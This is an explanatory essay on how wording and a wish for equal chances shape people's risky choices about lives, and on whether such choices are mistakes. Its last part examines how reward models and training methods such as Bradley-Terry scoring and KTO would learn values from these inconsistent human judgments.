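A student whose aim was to give each family a 50% chance should want to rule out later changes. When Andreoni and colleagues offered this option, students took it 41% of the time and asked to keep their freedom to revise 30% of the time. But students who had earlier switched at every opportunity asked to keep that freedom more than half the time and gave it up only 17% of the time. Many of them appear to follow a rule of dividing equally whatever is still undecided, and to see no conflict in applying it both before and after the draw.

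These preferences were strong. In another version, students could increase the donation by giving all their tickets to the family they had favoured less. They turned down an extra $5 on top of the $10 prize 47% of the time.

The stakes were money, so the exact percentages may not carry over to lives. But Andreoni and colleagues suggest that the same tension affects the priority given to organ recipients. After a hospital holds a fair lottery for a treatment, its staff might want to help the patients who lost. If they redraw whenever this happens, the original chances no longer mean much.

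### Real stakes for other people

Most of these studies compare only two ways of sharing a risk. Rohde and Rohde (2015), in *Managing social risks*, compared five, using real payments. Each of 55 students in Rotterdam chose how ten others would be paid, knowing that one student's decision would count. In one version, everyone received either €10 or €5, with these arrangements:

- each person has a separate 50% chance of €10
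- one draw decides whether all ten get €10 or all get €5
- a lottery picks five people to get €10
- student numbers determine which five people get €10
- everyone gets €7.50

The last has no counterpart in choices about lives, because nobody can partly survive, but the others do have one. A lottery that picks five people resembles a sure option that saves a fixed number of people chosen at random. Choosing by student number resembles a sure option that saves particular people. The single draw resembles the gamble in the disease problem.

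| Preferred arrangement | Alternative | Share preferring it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate chances | Lottery picks a fixed number | 73% |
| One draw for all | Lottery picks a fixed number | 61% |
| Separate chances | One draw for all | 58% |
| Lottery picks a fixed number | Student numbers decide | 68% |
| One draw for all | Student numbers decide | 64% |

These figures average three versions with different odds. The first row has the same structure as the choice between independent 1% risks and one death by lottery. The result agrees with Keller and Sarin's and disagrees with Hammerton and colleagues'. The second row has the same structure as the disease problem, and most students chose the equivalent of the gamble even though nothing was described as a loss.

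In the first three rows, the total payment is fixed when a lottery picks the winners, varies somewhat with separate chances and varies most with a single draw. Students liked separate chances best and the lottery with a fixed total least, so their preferences don't fit a simple dislike of variation in the total or a simple liking for it. Rohde and Rohde suggest that the students may have been reluctant to feel responsible for what happened to others. Deciding that exactly five people will lose may feel more like causing the losses than letting each person take their chances does. A planner dealing with deaths might well choose differently, because even the unlucky participants went home with money and 52 of the 55 students were studying economics.

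### How fairness can pass for a risk attitude

Suppose a person is risk neutral about lives but prefers equal chances when two options have the same expected number of survivors. An analyst who records only the numbers of deaths and their probabilities will draw different conclusions about this person's risk attitude from different choices.

| Option with equal chances | Alternative | What the analyst infers |
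|---|---|---|
| Two people each have an independent 10% risk | Their risks are 5% and 15% | Risk seeking |
| A lottery picks one of four people to die | A coin toss decides whether two named people both die or nobody does | Risk averse |
| A lottery picks one of two people to die | A named person dies | Nothing, since there is one death either way |

In the first row, equal chances come with slightly more spread, which follows from Keeney's result. In the second row, the lottery gives each of the four people a 25% risk, while the other option gives each of the named pair a 50% risk and the other two none. Equal chances come with less spread here because exactly one person dies under the lottery. The person choosing has the same preference throughout, and only the way the options distribute the risk differs.

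Someone who follows Taurek and tosses a coin to decide whether to save one person or five is even harder for the analyst to understand. They accept an even chance of one or five survivors when they could have saved five for certain. No value curve that rises with the number of survivors can explain this choice, however the probabilities are weighted, so the analyst will probably record it as a mistake.

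A preference for equal chances could affect answers to the disease problem, which doesn't say who the 200 survivors would be. Readers who imagine a particular 200, perhaps those who live nearest the hospitals, may choose the gamble to give everyone the same one-in-three chance. They would not have this reason to gamble if they imagined a lottery choosing the survivors, because the chances would already be equal.

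In Rohde and Rohde's experiment, students clearly cared about equal chances when nothing else differed, but they preferred a single draw for everyone about as often when the alternative was a lottery as when it was a choice by student number. An experimenter could test whether the same is true of lives by telling half of the participants in the disease problem that the 200 survivors will be picked by lottery, and the other half that they will be picked by address.

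## Arguments over whether wording-dependent choices are mistakes

Telling people that a lottery will pick the 200 survivors gives them a new fact, so they can reasonably change their answer. Replacing "200 people will be saved" with "400 people will die" does not seem to give them one. The argument that a change of answer is then a mistake has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Both wordings describe the same outcomes with the same probabilities.
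2. Options with the same outcomes and probabilities give a person the same reasons for choosing.
3. Those reasons favour one of the two options.
4. So anyone who takes the sure option under one wording and gambles under the other goes against their own reasons at least once.

The third premise usually goes unstated. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues argue in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (2025) that it is often false.

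Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that making both choices is a mistake. Someone who cares about every life equally but hates to risk saving nobody probably makes the mistake when they gamble, while someone who thinks everyone in danger should have a chance of rescue probably makes it when they take the sure option. The argument also doesn't show that any particular student in the 1981 experiment made a mistake, since each of them saw one wording and chose once.

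### What the two choices cost together

Choices that depend on wording can lead to more deaths. Suppose two outbreaks each threaten 600 people, and an official reads about the first in terms of lives saved and the second in terms of deaths. In each outbreak, the official can choose a sure option or a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 people and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. With the parameters that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, prospect theory predicts that the official will take the sure option in the first outbreak if it saves more than about 174 people, but in the second only if it saves more than about 287. If the sure option saves 180 people in the first outbreak and 280 in the second, the theory predicts that the official will take the sure option in the first and gamble in the second, which saves 380 people on average. The reverse choices would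 save 480 on average.

| Choices | Total survivors if the gamble succeeds | Total survivors if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sure option first, then gamble (predicted) | 780 | 180 |
| Gamble first, then sure option | 880 | 280 |

The predicted choices save 100 fewer people than the other pair of choices, whether the gamble succeeds or fails. Both pairs have the same chance of success, so no attitude to risk can justify the predicted choices.

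Kahneman and Tversky described a trap of this kind in 1984. McKenzie and colleagues accept that falling into it is an error, but doubt that such traps are common outside the laboratory. They also suggest that people protect themselves by repeating an arbitrary first choice when they face a related problem. That works only if people notice that the problems are related, and an official who gets two reports from different agencies, months apart, might not.

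### Whether readers imagine the same facts

The original problem does not say how the programmes "combat the disease". In *Impact of Psychological Research on Moral Theory*, Dreisbach (2012) argues that readers fill this gap differently under the two wordings. "Saved" suggests that the 600 people are still healthy, so a reader may imagine a proven vaccine with 200 doses and an untested one for everyone. "Die" suggests that they are already infected, so a reader may imagine a proven treatment that works for some patients and an experimental one that could work for all.

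Gambling on the untested vaccine endangers 200 people whom the proven one would certainly protect. If everyone is already dying, it may seem fairer to give them all the same chance. A person who imagined these two situations could choose differently in each without being inconsistent.

Dreisbach later developed the argument with the philosopher Daniel Guevara. According to *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons* (Żuradzki, 2022), they also suggested that people might take the loss wording as a hint of "something lethal about the intervention itself".

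Colombo (2018), in *Doing, Allowing, Gains, and Losses*, proposes that the wording changes how people classify their own role. If the starting point is that everyone dies, the sure option looks like rescuing 200 people and allowing the other 400 to die. If the starting point is that everyone lives, the same option looks like killing 400. Most people think doing harm is worse than allowing it, so in the second case they gamble to avoid doing harm.

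This explanation does not by itself predict that people will gamble under the loss wording. Suppose a death one causes is k times as bad as a death one allows. The sure option then has a badness of 400k, and the gamble has an expected badness of 2/3 × 600k, which is also 400k, so the options tie whatever the value of k. To predict gambling, Colombo must also assume that people especially object to causing harm for certain, which is already an attitude to risk.

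Colombo's account also explains why people reverse their choices but doesn't justify the reversal, because if the facts are the same, choosing a programme can't be killing under one description and letting die under the other. The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that it is letting die under both, because the disease kills the people, and that anyone who sees this will stop reversing their choice. Colombo objects that Kamm relies on a definition of harming that she already holds, while philosophers usually build such definitions from intuitions about cases. Colombo concedes that wording can influence these intuitions, but expects it to do so mainly in unclear cases like the disease problem.

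In 1998, Tamara Horowitz argued that prospect theory can explain why people judge killing to be worse than letting die, which would make those judgments poor evidence for a moral principle. Kamm replies that the distinction between gains and losses is about how people end up, while the distinction between doing and allowing is about how someone brought that about. Colombo agrees with Kamm on this point.

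An experimenter could test the causal explanations by stating the facts more explicitly. *Harms, Benefits, and Framing Effects* (2017), a blog post, suggests writing that 400 people "will die of the disease" and predicts that the reversal will remain. A commenter objected that "if program A is adopted, 400 people will die of the disease" can still sound as though the programme causes the deaths. The author then suggested writing that there will "still" be 400 people who die. The post offers no data, but the revised wording would be worth testing. A test of Dreisbach's account would also tell every participant whether the 600 people are already infected.

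Żuradzki and colleagues asked people to rate whether each programme "will harm many people" or "will kill many people", and found no significant differences between the programmes. This is only weak evidence against the causal stories, because participants had just seen all four descriptions together and could tell that they matched. Showing each wording to a separate group would be a stronger test.

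Problems about money are harder to explain with the causal stories. In the experiment with groups of 50, wording shifted choices about money roughly as much as choices about lives, even though choosing between two cash gambles involves neither killing nor letting die. However, Jou and colleagues found no framing effect when they explained that the numbers resulted from a vaccine shortage. Dreisbach's account predicts this, but so does the idea that people read the numbers as minimums when they aren't given such an explanation.

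Żuradzki proposes fairness as a further reason behind the usual choices. The gamble treats everyone alike, since all 600 people have the same chance and share the same fate. In a study of 164 people, participants rated the gamble fairer than the sure option, and rated it fairest under the gain wording. Fairness is therefore a poor explanation of the reversal, because it would lead people to gamble more under the gain wording, when in fact they gamble less.

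### Whether the choice of words carries information

Two statements can be logically equivalent and still tell a listener different things. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of a glass with water up to the middle. Speakers are more likely to call it "half empty" if it used to be full, so a listener who hears "half empty" learns something about its past. In one experiment, people had to pour water from a full cup into an empty one and then put "a half-empty cup" at the edge of the table. They tended to pick the cup that had been full.

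A doctor who says that 85% of patients survive a treatment, rather than that 15% die, may be hinting that it works better than the alternatives, and a patient who responds to that hint isn't making a mistake.

Leong and colleagues (2017) tested this explanation by describing a basketball player as having either "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60% of shots". People valued the player more under the first description, but the difference was much smaller among those who knew the game well. These people already knew how often players usually score, so they could learn little from the wording. They still showed an ordinary framing effect when they judged a medical treatment, so knowing basketball had not made them immune to wording in general.

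In six experiments with 1,211 people, Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025, *From preference shifts to information leaks*) varied how much listeners could learn from a speaker's choice of words. The framing effect shrank consistently when speaker and listener were competitors, which gave the listener a reason to distrust any hint in the wording. It shrank only occasionally when the speaker had little freedom to choose the words, although any hint should be worthless in that case too.

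The disease problem is harder to explain this way because both options have the same kind of wording. If a speaker sounds hopeful about both programmes, the tone gives no reason to prefer either. McKenzie and colleagues, who did much to develop the information account, acknowledge that nobody has established it for choices like this.

The hint might instead come from what the description of the sure option leaves out. A speaker who mentions only the survivors of one programme, but both possible results of the other, may seem to be recommending the first. This would fit DeKay's finding that most of the standard effect came from which part of the sure outcome people read about, but it would not explain the 10-point gap that remained when he described both options completely. Experimenters could test the idea by telling participants that a computer picked the wording at random.

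It is therefore doubtful that the two wordings of the standard problem give people the same information, but much more likely that they do when the options are described completely. The wording effect is also much smaller with complete descriptions, so the 50-point gap found in 1981 greatly overstates how often people treat the same information inconsistently.

### Whether a description can bring out a reason

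The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends some framing effects even when people know that two descriptions fit the same outcome. One of his examples is Agamemnon, whose fleet cannot sail unless he sacrifices his daughter to a goddess. Agamemnon knows that obeying the goddess and murdering his daughter are the same act, yet he prefers obeying the goddess to failing his fleet, and failing his fleet to murdering his daughter.

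Bermúdez argues that each description brings out something that matters. In his view, a rational person who faces a conflict between these considerations should look at the choice from both sides, and may have different preferences from each side until the conflict is resolved.

The natural reply to Bermúdez is that Agamemnon's preferences hold only other things being equal. He has a reason to obey and a reason to spare his daughter, however the sacrifice is described. A description may help him notice a reason, but once he has noticed both, it shouldn't change how much each one matters. This reply is convincing as far as it goes. On this view, people who see one wording may miss a reason that people who see the other wording notice, which makes their choices understandable but poorly informed. Mandel objects instead that Bermúdez pays too little attention to whether the descriptions in framing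 experiments are equivalent.

Bermúdez doesn't extend his defence to the disease problem, which he counts among the simple cases where a description merely primes a response. (The comparison with priming may be out of date, because *priming effects are fake but framing effects are real* points out that many priming experiments have failed to replicate while framing experiments have held up.) McKenzie and colleagues consider how the defence might apply anyway. A person might aim to guarantee that at least some people survive, or to create a chance that everyone does. The gain wording could draw attention to the first aim and the loss wording to the second.

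Both aims are available under both wordings, so the reply about Agamemnon applies here too. But weighing the two aims may not settle which option is better. Suppose a person cannot say exactly how many certain survivors the gamble is worth, only that it is more than 150 and fewer than 250. If the sure option saves 200, neither option is better by this person's own standards, and they can choose according to the wording without going against any reason they have.

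Economists would say that this person has incomplete preferences, not that they are indifferent. An indifferent person would choose the certain option if it saved one more life, while someone with incomplete preferences would be just as undecided at 190 or 210 certain survivors as at 200. The results of Zhou and colleagues count against indifference, but someone with incomplete preferences could remain undecided after the small changes they made to the gamble's average outcome.

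Larger changes in the number of certain survivors would be more revealing, because at 260 the person in the example should take the sure option under either wording. An experimenter could ask people for the range in which they feel undecided, then check whether the wording still affects their choices outside it. For incomplete preferences to excuse a chooser with the 1992 parameters, that range would have to run from about 174 to 287 survivors. Some people may be that unsure, but this wasn't tested in any experiment described here. Incomplete preferences also don't excuse the official with two outbreaks, who could have saved 100 more people for certain by choosing the other option in both.

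### What people think of their own reversals

Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1984, without giving figures, that people who see their conflicting answers are typically puzzled and want to be consistent. In 1993, Deborah Frisch reported that among participants whose choices reversed between the two versions of the disease problem, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another agreed that they should have treated the versions the same.

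McKenzie and colleagues showed people both wordings of a slightly modified disease problem. Under the gain wording, 71% chose the sure option, compared with 55% under the loss wording, and about 20% of people changed their answer in line with the framing effect. Participants then rated how reasonable it was to answer the two versions differently, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 1.3 among those who had shown the effect and 0.1 among the others. Reading one argument for consistency and one against it hardly affected the ratings. These results include only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension question about the arguments.

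People who have just contradicted themselves have a motive to call the contradiction reasonable, so their ratings are weak evidence that it is. The results do undermine Kahneman's later claim that people susceptible to framing wish they were not, because many of them seem fairly comfortable with their susceptibility.

### Framing and the reliability of moral intuitions

If wording changes moral judgments, this may also threaten moral intuitionism, the view that some moral judgments are justified without support from any other belief. On one common version, such judgments are justified only if the process that produces them is usually right. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, argue that framing effects are evidence against this reliability, because when two equivalent descriptions produce judgments that cannot both be correct, one must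 be wrong, "even if we do not know which one".

McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. In experiments that showed each wording to a different group, the average effect of wording was d = 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57). Small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing from the literature, and unusually many results fell right at the threshold of statistical significance. McDonald and colleagues therefore added 93 hypothetical results to make the pattern symmetrical, which lowered the estimate to 0.22 (0.16 to 0.28).

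The lower figure is probably too low for the disease problem, given the 0.60 that Klein and colleagues found. Filling in missing studies this way assumes that an uneven pattern comes from unpublished results, but the pattern can also arise when small and large studies use different problems or participants.

These averages imply a minimum rate of error. Under Kühberger's conversion, a d of 0.50 means that at least about 24% of people would answer differently under the other wording. If only one answer is correct, each of these people is wrong under one of the two wordings, so at least 12% of all judgments are wrong. With a d of 0.22, the minimum is about 5%. The true rate could be much higher, since some people may switch in the opposite direction and others may be consistently wrong.

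An intuitionist could accept an error rate of 5% or even 12%, at least when little is at stake. McDonald and colleagues reply that moral mistakes sometimes have very serious consequences, and that people should confirm their intuitions by reasoning in those cases. But the calculation assumes that only one answer is correct. If morality permits either programme, as Yeo's respondents could say about the ship's captain, two people can choose differently without either being wrong.

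The evidence is also narrower than the title of the meta-analysis suggests. About 85% of the effects came from the disease problem or a modified version of it. People are asked which programme they favour, which is not quite the same as judging it morally right. The results are good evidence that intuitions about this kind of rescue are unstable, but much weaker evidence on whether, for example, the intuition that torture is wrong depends on wording.

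### Correcting choices with prospect theory

In 2001, Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed a method for advisers who regard violations of expected utility theory as errors and want to correct them while respecting what people value. The adviser fits prospect theory to a person's choices, keeps the value curve, and discards the probability weights and the extra weight on losses. The adviser then uses the curve with accurate probabilities to calculate what the person should choose.

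Thoma raises two objections. For the sake of argument, she accepts that expected utility theory is the right standard and that prospect theory describes people well, so neither objection requires her to defend the original choices.

Her first objection is that the fitted curve may not measure what matters to the person. It assigns values only to outcomes, but people may also care about features of the gamble itself, such as the chance of avoiding any loss. Two people can make the same choices, and so get the same curve, even if one cares only about outcomes and the other does not. An adviser who knows only their choices can't tell them apart. Similarly, the extra weight on losses could be a distortion, or the person could care more about losses.

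Some evidence supports the curve. Thoma cites studies in which curves fitted with prospect theory agreed with how strongly people said they preferred one outcome to another when no risk was involved. But one of these studies used only simple gambles over gains of money, so she doesn't think an adviser can rely on the agreement in general.

Thoma's second objection applies even if the curve is accurate. She imagines a Cookie Monster who values every cookie equally and prefers 47 cookies for certain to an even chance of 100 or none. A cousin who values cookies the same way prefers the gamble. The correction would make both of them gamble, though neither seems irrational, since they have the same goal and differ only in how much risk they will accept.

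The same thing can happen with lives. Take the person who would give up a one-in-three chance of saving 600 people for 150 certain survivors, and suppose that the fitted model has a straight value curve and a weight of 0.25 on that chance. If the sure option saves 190 people, the adviser has two ways to bring this person into line with expected utility theory:

| Method | Certain survivors worth as much as the gamble | Recommendation |
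|---|---|---|
| Keep the straight curve and use the accurate probability | 200 | Gamble |
| Find the expected utility curve closest to the person's choices (N^0.79) | 150 | Save 190 for certain |

Thoma prefers the second method because it changes people's choices no more than consistency requires. The first treats all of this person's caution as an error, which assumes they were trying to be risk neutral and failed.

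Her argument concerns people who choose for their own good. Someone who decides about strangers' lives has a weaker claim to deference, because other people bear the consequences. A government might therefore be entitled to overrule a cautious official and require risk neutrality. But it would need a moral argument for that policy, such as the equal worth of every life together with a defence of expected utility theory. It could not justify the policy by claiming to give the official what they really wanted.

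The correction also doesn't remove the reversal that seemed to make it necessary. Thoma notes that it can leave some dependence on the reference point. With the 1992 curve and accurate probabilities, the gamble is worth about 172 certain survivors under the gain wording and about 222 under the loss wording. A person offered 200 certain survivors would still take the sure option under the gain wording and gamble under the loss wording. The correction narrows the gap between the wordings from over 110 lives to about 50. To close it, the adviser has to decide whether to count lives as saved or as lost, and can't settle that from the person's inconsistent choices.

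### Risk aversion and fairness under both wordings

The argument from description invariance is no objection to someone who chooses the sure option under both wordings. Such people may be common. When DeKay used complete descriptions, 75% of choices under one wording and 65% under the other favoured the sure option. If his groups were alike, at least 40% of choices would have favoured it under both wordings, though only one of his four problems was about human lives.

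A person with stable risk aversion who saves 180 people for certain, instead of taking a one-in-three chance of saving 600, gives up 20 lives on average but avoids a two-in-three chance that nobody survives. The official who reversed between two outbreaks gave up 100 lives and got nothing in return. The first choice doesn't involve a mistake about what the options are. Whether it is acceptable depends on whether expected utility theory or an alternative such as Buchak's is right, and on how much risk one person may take with other people's lives.

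A stable concern for equal chances needs a different defence. Critics such as Broome think that tossing a coin to decide whether to save one person or five loses too many lives, but that is a moral disagreement. An adviser who corrected the choice using a curve that assigns a value to each number of survivors would leave out the person's reason for making it, because equal chances are a feature of the lottery, not of the number who live.

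Some choices that people explain by fairness are not stable in this way. Ubel's participants were about twice as likely to choose the cheaper of two tests if they had already answered a version in which that test reached everyone. Fairness can't justify that difference, just as caution can't justify reversing a choice when "saved" is changed to "die".

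## What a model fitted to these judgments would learn

Developers train many AI systems on people's choices between two options. If wording affects those choices, it also affects the training data. Suppose a developer wants a system that advises on public health programmes and uses answers to the disease problem to teach it what people value. This is a small case of value learning, which means inferring from human choices or judgments what an AI system should pursue. What the system learns will depend on how the developer treats the wording.

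### From choices to scores

The usual first step is to build a reward model, a program that gives each option a score. Most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person chooses option A over option B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, describe the standard way of fitting the scores, which is to adjust them until the choices people actually made are as probable as possible. With a single pair of options, the best fit makes the predicted share equal the observed share, so A's lead over B is the logarithm of the ratio of the two shares. With the 1981 results, the sure option's lead over the gamble is

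Gain wording only: ln(0.72/0.28) = 0.94

Loss wording only: ln(0.22/0.78) = −1.27

Equal mix of the two: ln(0.47/0.53) = −0.12

A real reward model would learn from thousands of different comparisons, but this illustration shows what can go wrong. The mixed data make people look almost indifferent, although neither group of students was. A system that always picks the option with the higher score will choose the gamble every time, because its score is 0.12 higher. If 57% of the students had read the gain wording instead of 50%, the system would choose the sure option every time.

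The scores also don't distinguish disagreement from weak preference. A lead of 0.94 could equally come from a group in which 72% of people firmly prefer the sure option or one in which everyone leans slightly towards it.

### Four ways to treat the wording

Economists who study choices like these call the wording a frame. Salant and Rubinstein's *(A, f)* (2008) defines a frame as information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but still affects the choice. A developer can handle the frame in at least four ways.

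| Treatment | Assumption | Sure option's lead, 1981 shares |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the wording | Its effects cancel out in the data | −0.12 |
| Let the score depend on it | The wording matters, or prediction is the only goal | 0.94 or −1.27 |
| Model it as a bias and subtract it | The developer knows the form of the bias | −0.16, if both wordings push equally hard |
| Keep judgments that hold under both wordings | Consistent choices reveal what people prefer | −0.24 among consistent people, none for the rest |

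If a program receives only the numbers of survivors and their probabilities, without the wording that frames them, people will appear to choose sometimes one option and sometimes the other. Salant and Rubinstein show that an observer who can't see the frame may be unable to distinguish a person whose choices depend on it from one who is indifferent. The two need different advice, because an indifferent person would take the sure option if it saved one more life.

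A reward model that takes text as input receives the wording along with the numbers, so its score can come to depend on the wording without anyone deciding that it should. A model that scores this way predicts people's choices best, but it also reproduces the pattern that led the official with two outbreaks to lose 100 lives. It also lets whoever writes the briefing determine the advice through the choice of wording.

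The treatment is reasonable if the wording tells people something about the outcomes, as it does for readers who take "200 people will be saved" as a minimum. Salant and Rubinstein warn against treating relevant information as a frame. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) suggest one way to distinguish the two: ask whether a feature of the decision would change if someone else made it. The patients' fate under each programme stays the same when a planner takes over from the official, but the planner may have read a different briefing. By this test, the wording is part of the act of choosing, not part of the outcome.

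The simplest way to subtract the bias is to assume that the gain wording raises the sure option's lead by some amount and the loss wording lowers it by the same amount. The underlying lead is then halfway between 0.94 and −1.27, or −0.16. Nothing in the data supports the assumption that the two effects are equal in size. If only the loss wording distorted people's choices, the underlying lead would be 0.94.

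*Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) points out that conclusions about what people want often depend on the analyst's model of behaviour, and that people's choices may not show which model is right. The correction based on prospect theory that Thoma criticises has the same weakness. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* notes that most reward learning already removes one kind of bias, because it treats departures from a person's best option as random noise. The Bradley–Terry model also treats them this way, but random noise alone cannot produce opposite majorities under the two wordings.

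Bernheim and Rangel's approach keeps only the preferences that hold under both wordings. It counts one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. For a chooser with the 1992 prospect-theory parameters, it gives no ranking when the sure option saves between about 174 and 287 people, so the system needs another rule, such as asking a human. Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst discard choices made while confused or manipulated, but accept that patterns of choice alone cannot determine which ones to discard.

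This requires seeing each person's answers to both wordings. Goldin and Reck have a method for when each person saw only one. They assume that people are randomly assigned a wording, that those who would choose the same option under both wordings prefer that option, and that nobody would gamble under the gain wording but take the sure option under the loss wording. Under these assumptions, the 22% who took the sure option under the loss wording would also have taken it under the gain wording, and the 28% who gambled under the gain wording would also have gambled under the loss wording. So half of the students were consistent, and 44% of those preferred the sure option.

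The preferences of the other half remain unknown, so the share of all students who preferred the sure option could be anywhere from 22% to 72%. Goldin and Reck found in data on pension plans that employees' preferences were strongly related to how much the default option swayed them, so a developer who assumes that the two halves want the same things may be wrong. If the wording also pushed some students the unexpected way, the range widens to 0% to 94%.

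Three of the treatments give the gamble a slight lead in the 1981 data, but their agreement means little because the same calculations favor the sure option when they use the pooled shares of 63% and 41% from later studies. The sure option then leads by 0.08 if the developer either ignores the wording or subtracts an equal push, and by 0.10 among consistent people. A system that turned such small leads into a fixed policy would make opposite decisions depending on which experiments supplied its data.

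### Why more choices would not settle it

Collecting more choices would give more precise shares, but it wouldn't show which treatment is right. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general result of this kind in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. An observer sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

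Consider an official who takes the sure option when a report mentions lives saved and gambles when it mentions deaths. At least four accounts fit everything the official does:

| What the official wants | How the official chooses |
|---|---|
| As many survivors as possible | A procedure that the wording distorts |
| To match the programme to the wording | Perfectly rationally |
| Nothing at all | By fixed habit |
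| As many deaths as possible | The distorted procedure from the first row, aimed at the opposite of what the official wants |

A system that used the first account would try to save people, and one that used the last would try to kill them. The result holds even if the observer knows what the official would do in every possible situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest theory, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, doesn't help here. They measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any account that predicts the official's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, and the accounts in the second and third rows need almost nothing more. The last row is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses the goal and then reverses the procedure to compensate. Armstrong and Mindermann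 also argue, without proving it, that the sensible account is more complicated than the second and third because it has to specify how strong each bias is.

They conclude that a developer must add "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that can't be inferred from observation. Each of the four treatments of wording relies on one. Hardly anyone would object to assuming that officials don't want their patients to die, which rules out the last row. But the assumption that wording doesn't affect what people want, which rules out the second row, is less settled, because philosophers still argue about whether some wording-dependent choices are mistakes.

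Later work mostly accepts the result and looks for assumptions that are good enough:

- Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far people's behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward function goes wrong.
- *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how people behave from cases in which their goals are known. For lives, an experimenter could pay participants for each simulated survivor, measure how wording changes their choices, and apply the correction elsewhere. This assumes that wording affects people in the same way when they choose their own goals.
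- *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments reveals their reward function up to a constant. But the proof needs a model of how the person chooses, which is what Armstrong and Mindermann leave open.
- *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) finds that a system can separate some lasting biases from preferences if it intervenes instead of only watching. The finding covers biases that work through a person's beliefs.

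The last approach could help with people who read "200" as "at least 200", because a system can correct that belief. It is less clear whether this approach would help with the gap that remained under DeKay's complete descriptions, because those readers may have had accurate beliefs about the outcomes.

### When survivor counts hide a wish for equal chances

A developer can also go wrong by leaving something out of the data. Suppose two villages of 100 people each are in danger. A rescuer can either save 50 people picked by lottery from both villages, or toss a coin to decide whether everyone in the first village lives, which leaves the second village with no chance. Both plans save 50 people on average. Suppose also that 80% of people choose the lottery because it gives everyone the same 25% chance.

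A reward model that receives only survivor counts scores "50 for certain" 1.39 higher than "an even chance of 100 or none", which looks like risk aversion. If the rescuer must instead choose between saving the 50 people who live closest to the road and taking a one-in-four chance of saving all 200, the model will still favour the 50 certain survivors. The people who supplied the data may prefer the gamble, because it is now the option that gives everyone an equal chance.

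The developer could add each person's chance of survival to the data, which is how Heidari and colleagues describe policies. The reward model could separate fairness from risk attitude only if the data also recorded whether people live or die together.

### Raters who change their answers

Two studies of kidney transplants tested whether people's answers are fixed, as assumed in the examples so far, by asking them the same questions repeatedly. Participants read about two patients who differed in features such as expected years of life and number of dependants, and chose which one should get the only available kidney. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their features to make repeated questions harder to recognise.

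Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeated questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 30 people in one experiment and 82 in another. On controversial questions, an average of 10% to 18% of a person's answers differed from their most common answer to the same question. On uncontroversial questions in the larger experiment, the figure was 1% or less. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found rates of 6% to 20% among 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Answers changed most often on questions with more trade-offs.

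These percentages understate how often two answers conflict. If 14% of someone's answers differ from their usual one, two of their answers picked at random will disagree about 24% of the time.

A Bradley–Terry model treats such changes as a sign of weak preference. It gives a patient whom someone picks 99% of the time a lead of 4.6, and one picked 86% of the time a lead of 1.8. This is sensible if people change their answers because the choice is close, and the link with difficulty in both studies suggests that this is part of the reason. It would be misleading if they changed them because they were tired or distracted.

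Keswani and colleagues also fitted models to individual participants. A Bradley–Terry model's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules were both unstable than for the most stable people. Predictions for the unstable group got worse over time in three of four tests.

Some participants came to rely more heavily on the feature they considered most important. A developer might prefer their earlier answers if they did this to save effort, but their later ones if they had worked out what they thought. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone rarely show which explanation is right, and recommend asking people for their reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests that reasons would help only if the developer also assumes something about how well people understand their own thinking.

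Neither study varied the wording, and both asked members of the public about imaginary patients, but the results still matter for the disease problem. Random changes in people's answers go in both directions, so they can't create the gap between the two wordings. Some people will still, by chance, gamble under the gain wording and take the sure option under the loss wording, which violates Goldin and Reck's assumption that nobody moves in that direction. The estimate that 44% of consistent students preferred the sure option then becomes an upper limit.

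*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) suggests that capturing moral uncertainty may require training a system to match the whole distribution of human choices instead of predicting a single answer. In the example, such a system would reproduce the 47% to 53% split rather than learn a rule to gamble. But matching the split wouldn't reveal whether it came from two groups with firm views or from people whose choices depended on the wording.

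### Prospect theory inside a training objective

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, or KTO, is a method for training language models that borrows the value curve from prospect theory. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed it to learn from answers that people have simply marked as good or bad, without comparing pairs. Let r be the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to produce an answer than it was before this stage of training. The reference point z is the average of r over the answers the model itself produces. With the default weights, the value of an answer is

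Good answer: σ(β(r − z))

Bad answer: σ(β(z − r))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry formula, and β sets how quickly the curve flattens. Training pushes these values up, so good answers become more likely and bad ones less likely. The method leaves out probability weighting, because people who judge an answer don't see the probabilities of all the others.

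KTO matched or outperformed Direct Preference Optimization, a popular method that learns from pairs, on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. In one comparison on a mathematics test, KTO scored 53.5% and Direct Preference Optimization scored 40.0%. Replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line lowered KTO's score to 42.0%.

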